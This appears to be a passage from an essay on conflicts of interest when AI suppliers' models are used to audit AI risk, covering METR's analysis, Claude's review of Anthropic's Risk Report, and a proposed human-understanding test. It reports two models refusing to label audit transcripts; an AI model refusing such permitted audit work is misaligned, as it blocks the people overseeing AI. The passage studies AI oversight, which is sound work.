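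The supplier also decides what the reviewer may do. OpenAI's safety filters for hacking initially interfered with METR's analysis, and Wijk and colleagues call OpenAI's decision to switch them off crucial. They also relied on OpenAI for higher processing limits. Hall and Thompson wanted to test two more Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both models refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspected a different prompt would have worked, but kept the original so they could compare their results with METR's. Such refusals are probably a side effect of rules against misuse, but they can still stop an audit.

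Sometimes the supplier openly reviews itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the danger from the company's own models, includes a section with Claude's review of that assessment. This review is not an independent check, because Anthropic wrote the assessment, trained the reviewer and published the review. Claude may well still notice real weaknesses, and publishing its comments is better than keeping them private.

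Using a competitor's model would remove this conflict but could create another, because the competitor might benefit from a harsh report. AI companies are also unlikely to let outsiders send confidential transcripts to a rival's computers. An evaluator could instead use a model that anyone can download and run it on machines the supplier doesn't control. The supplier then couldn't change the model during the audit or see the material it was given. However, such models are usually less capable than the best commercial ones.

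Whichever model an evaluator uses, people still have to understand the result well enough to take responsibility for it. Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to test this inside AI companies. An independent auditor would choose an important piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work that depended on it would stop until they could. Evaluators could use the same test on themselves before publishing a report. METR's investigators acknowledge that they relied on an AI summary for some of their anecdotes because they could not read the transcript closely enough to verify what had happened.
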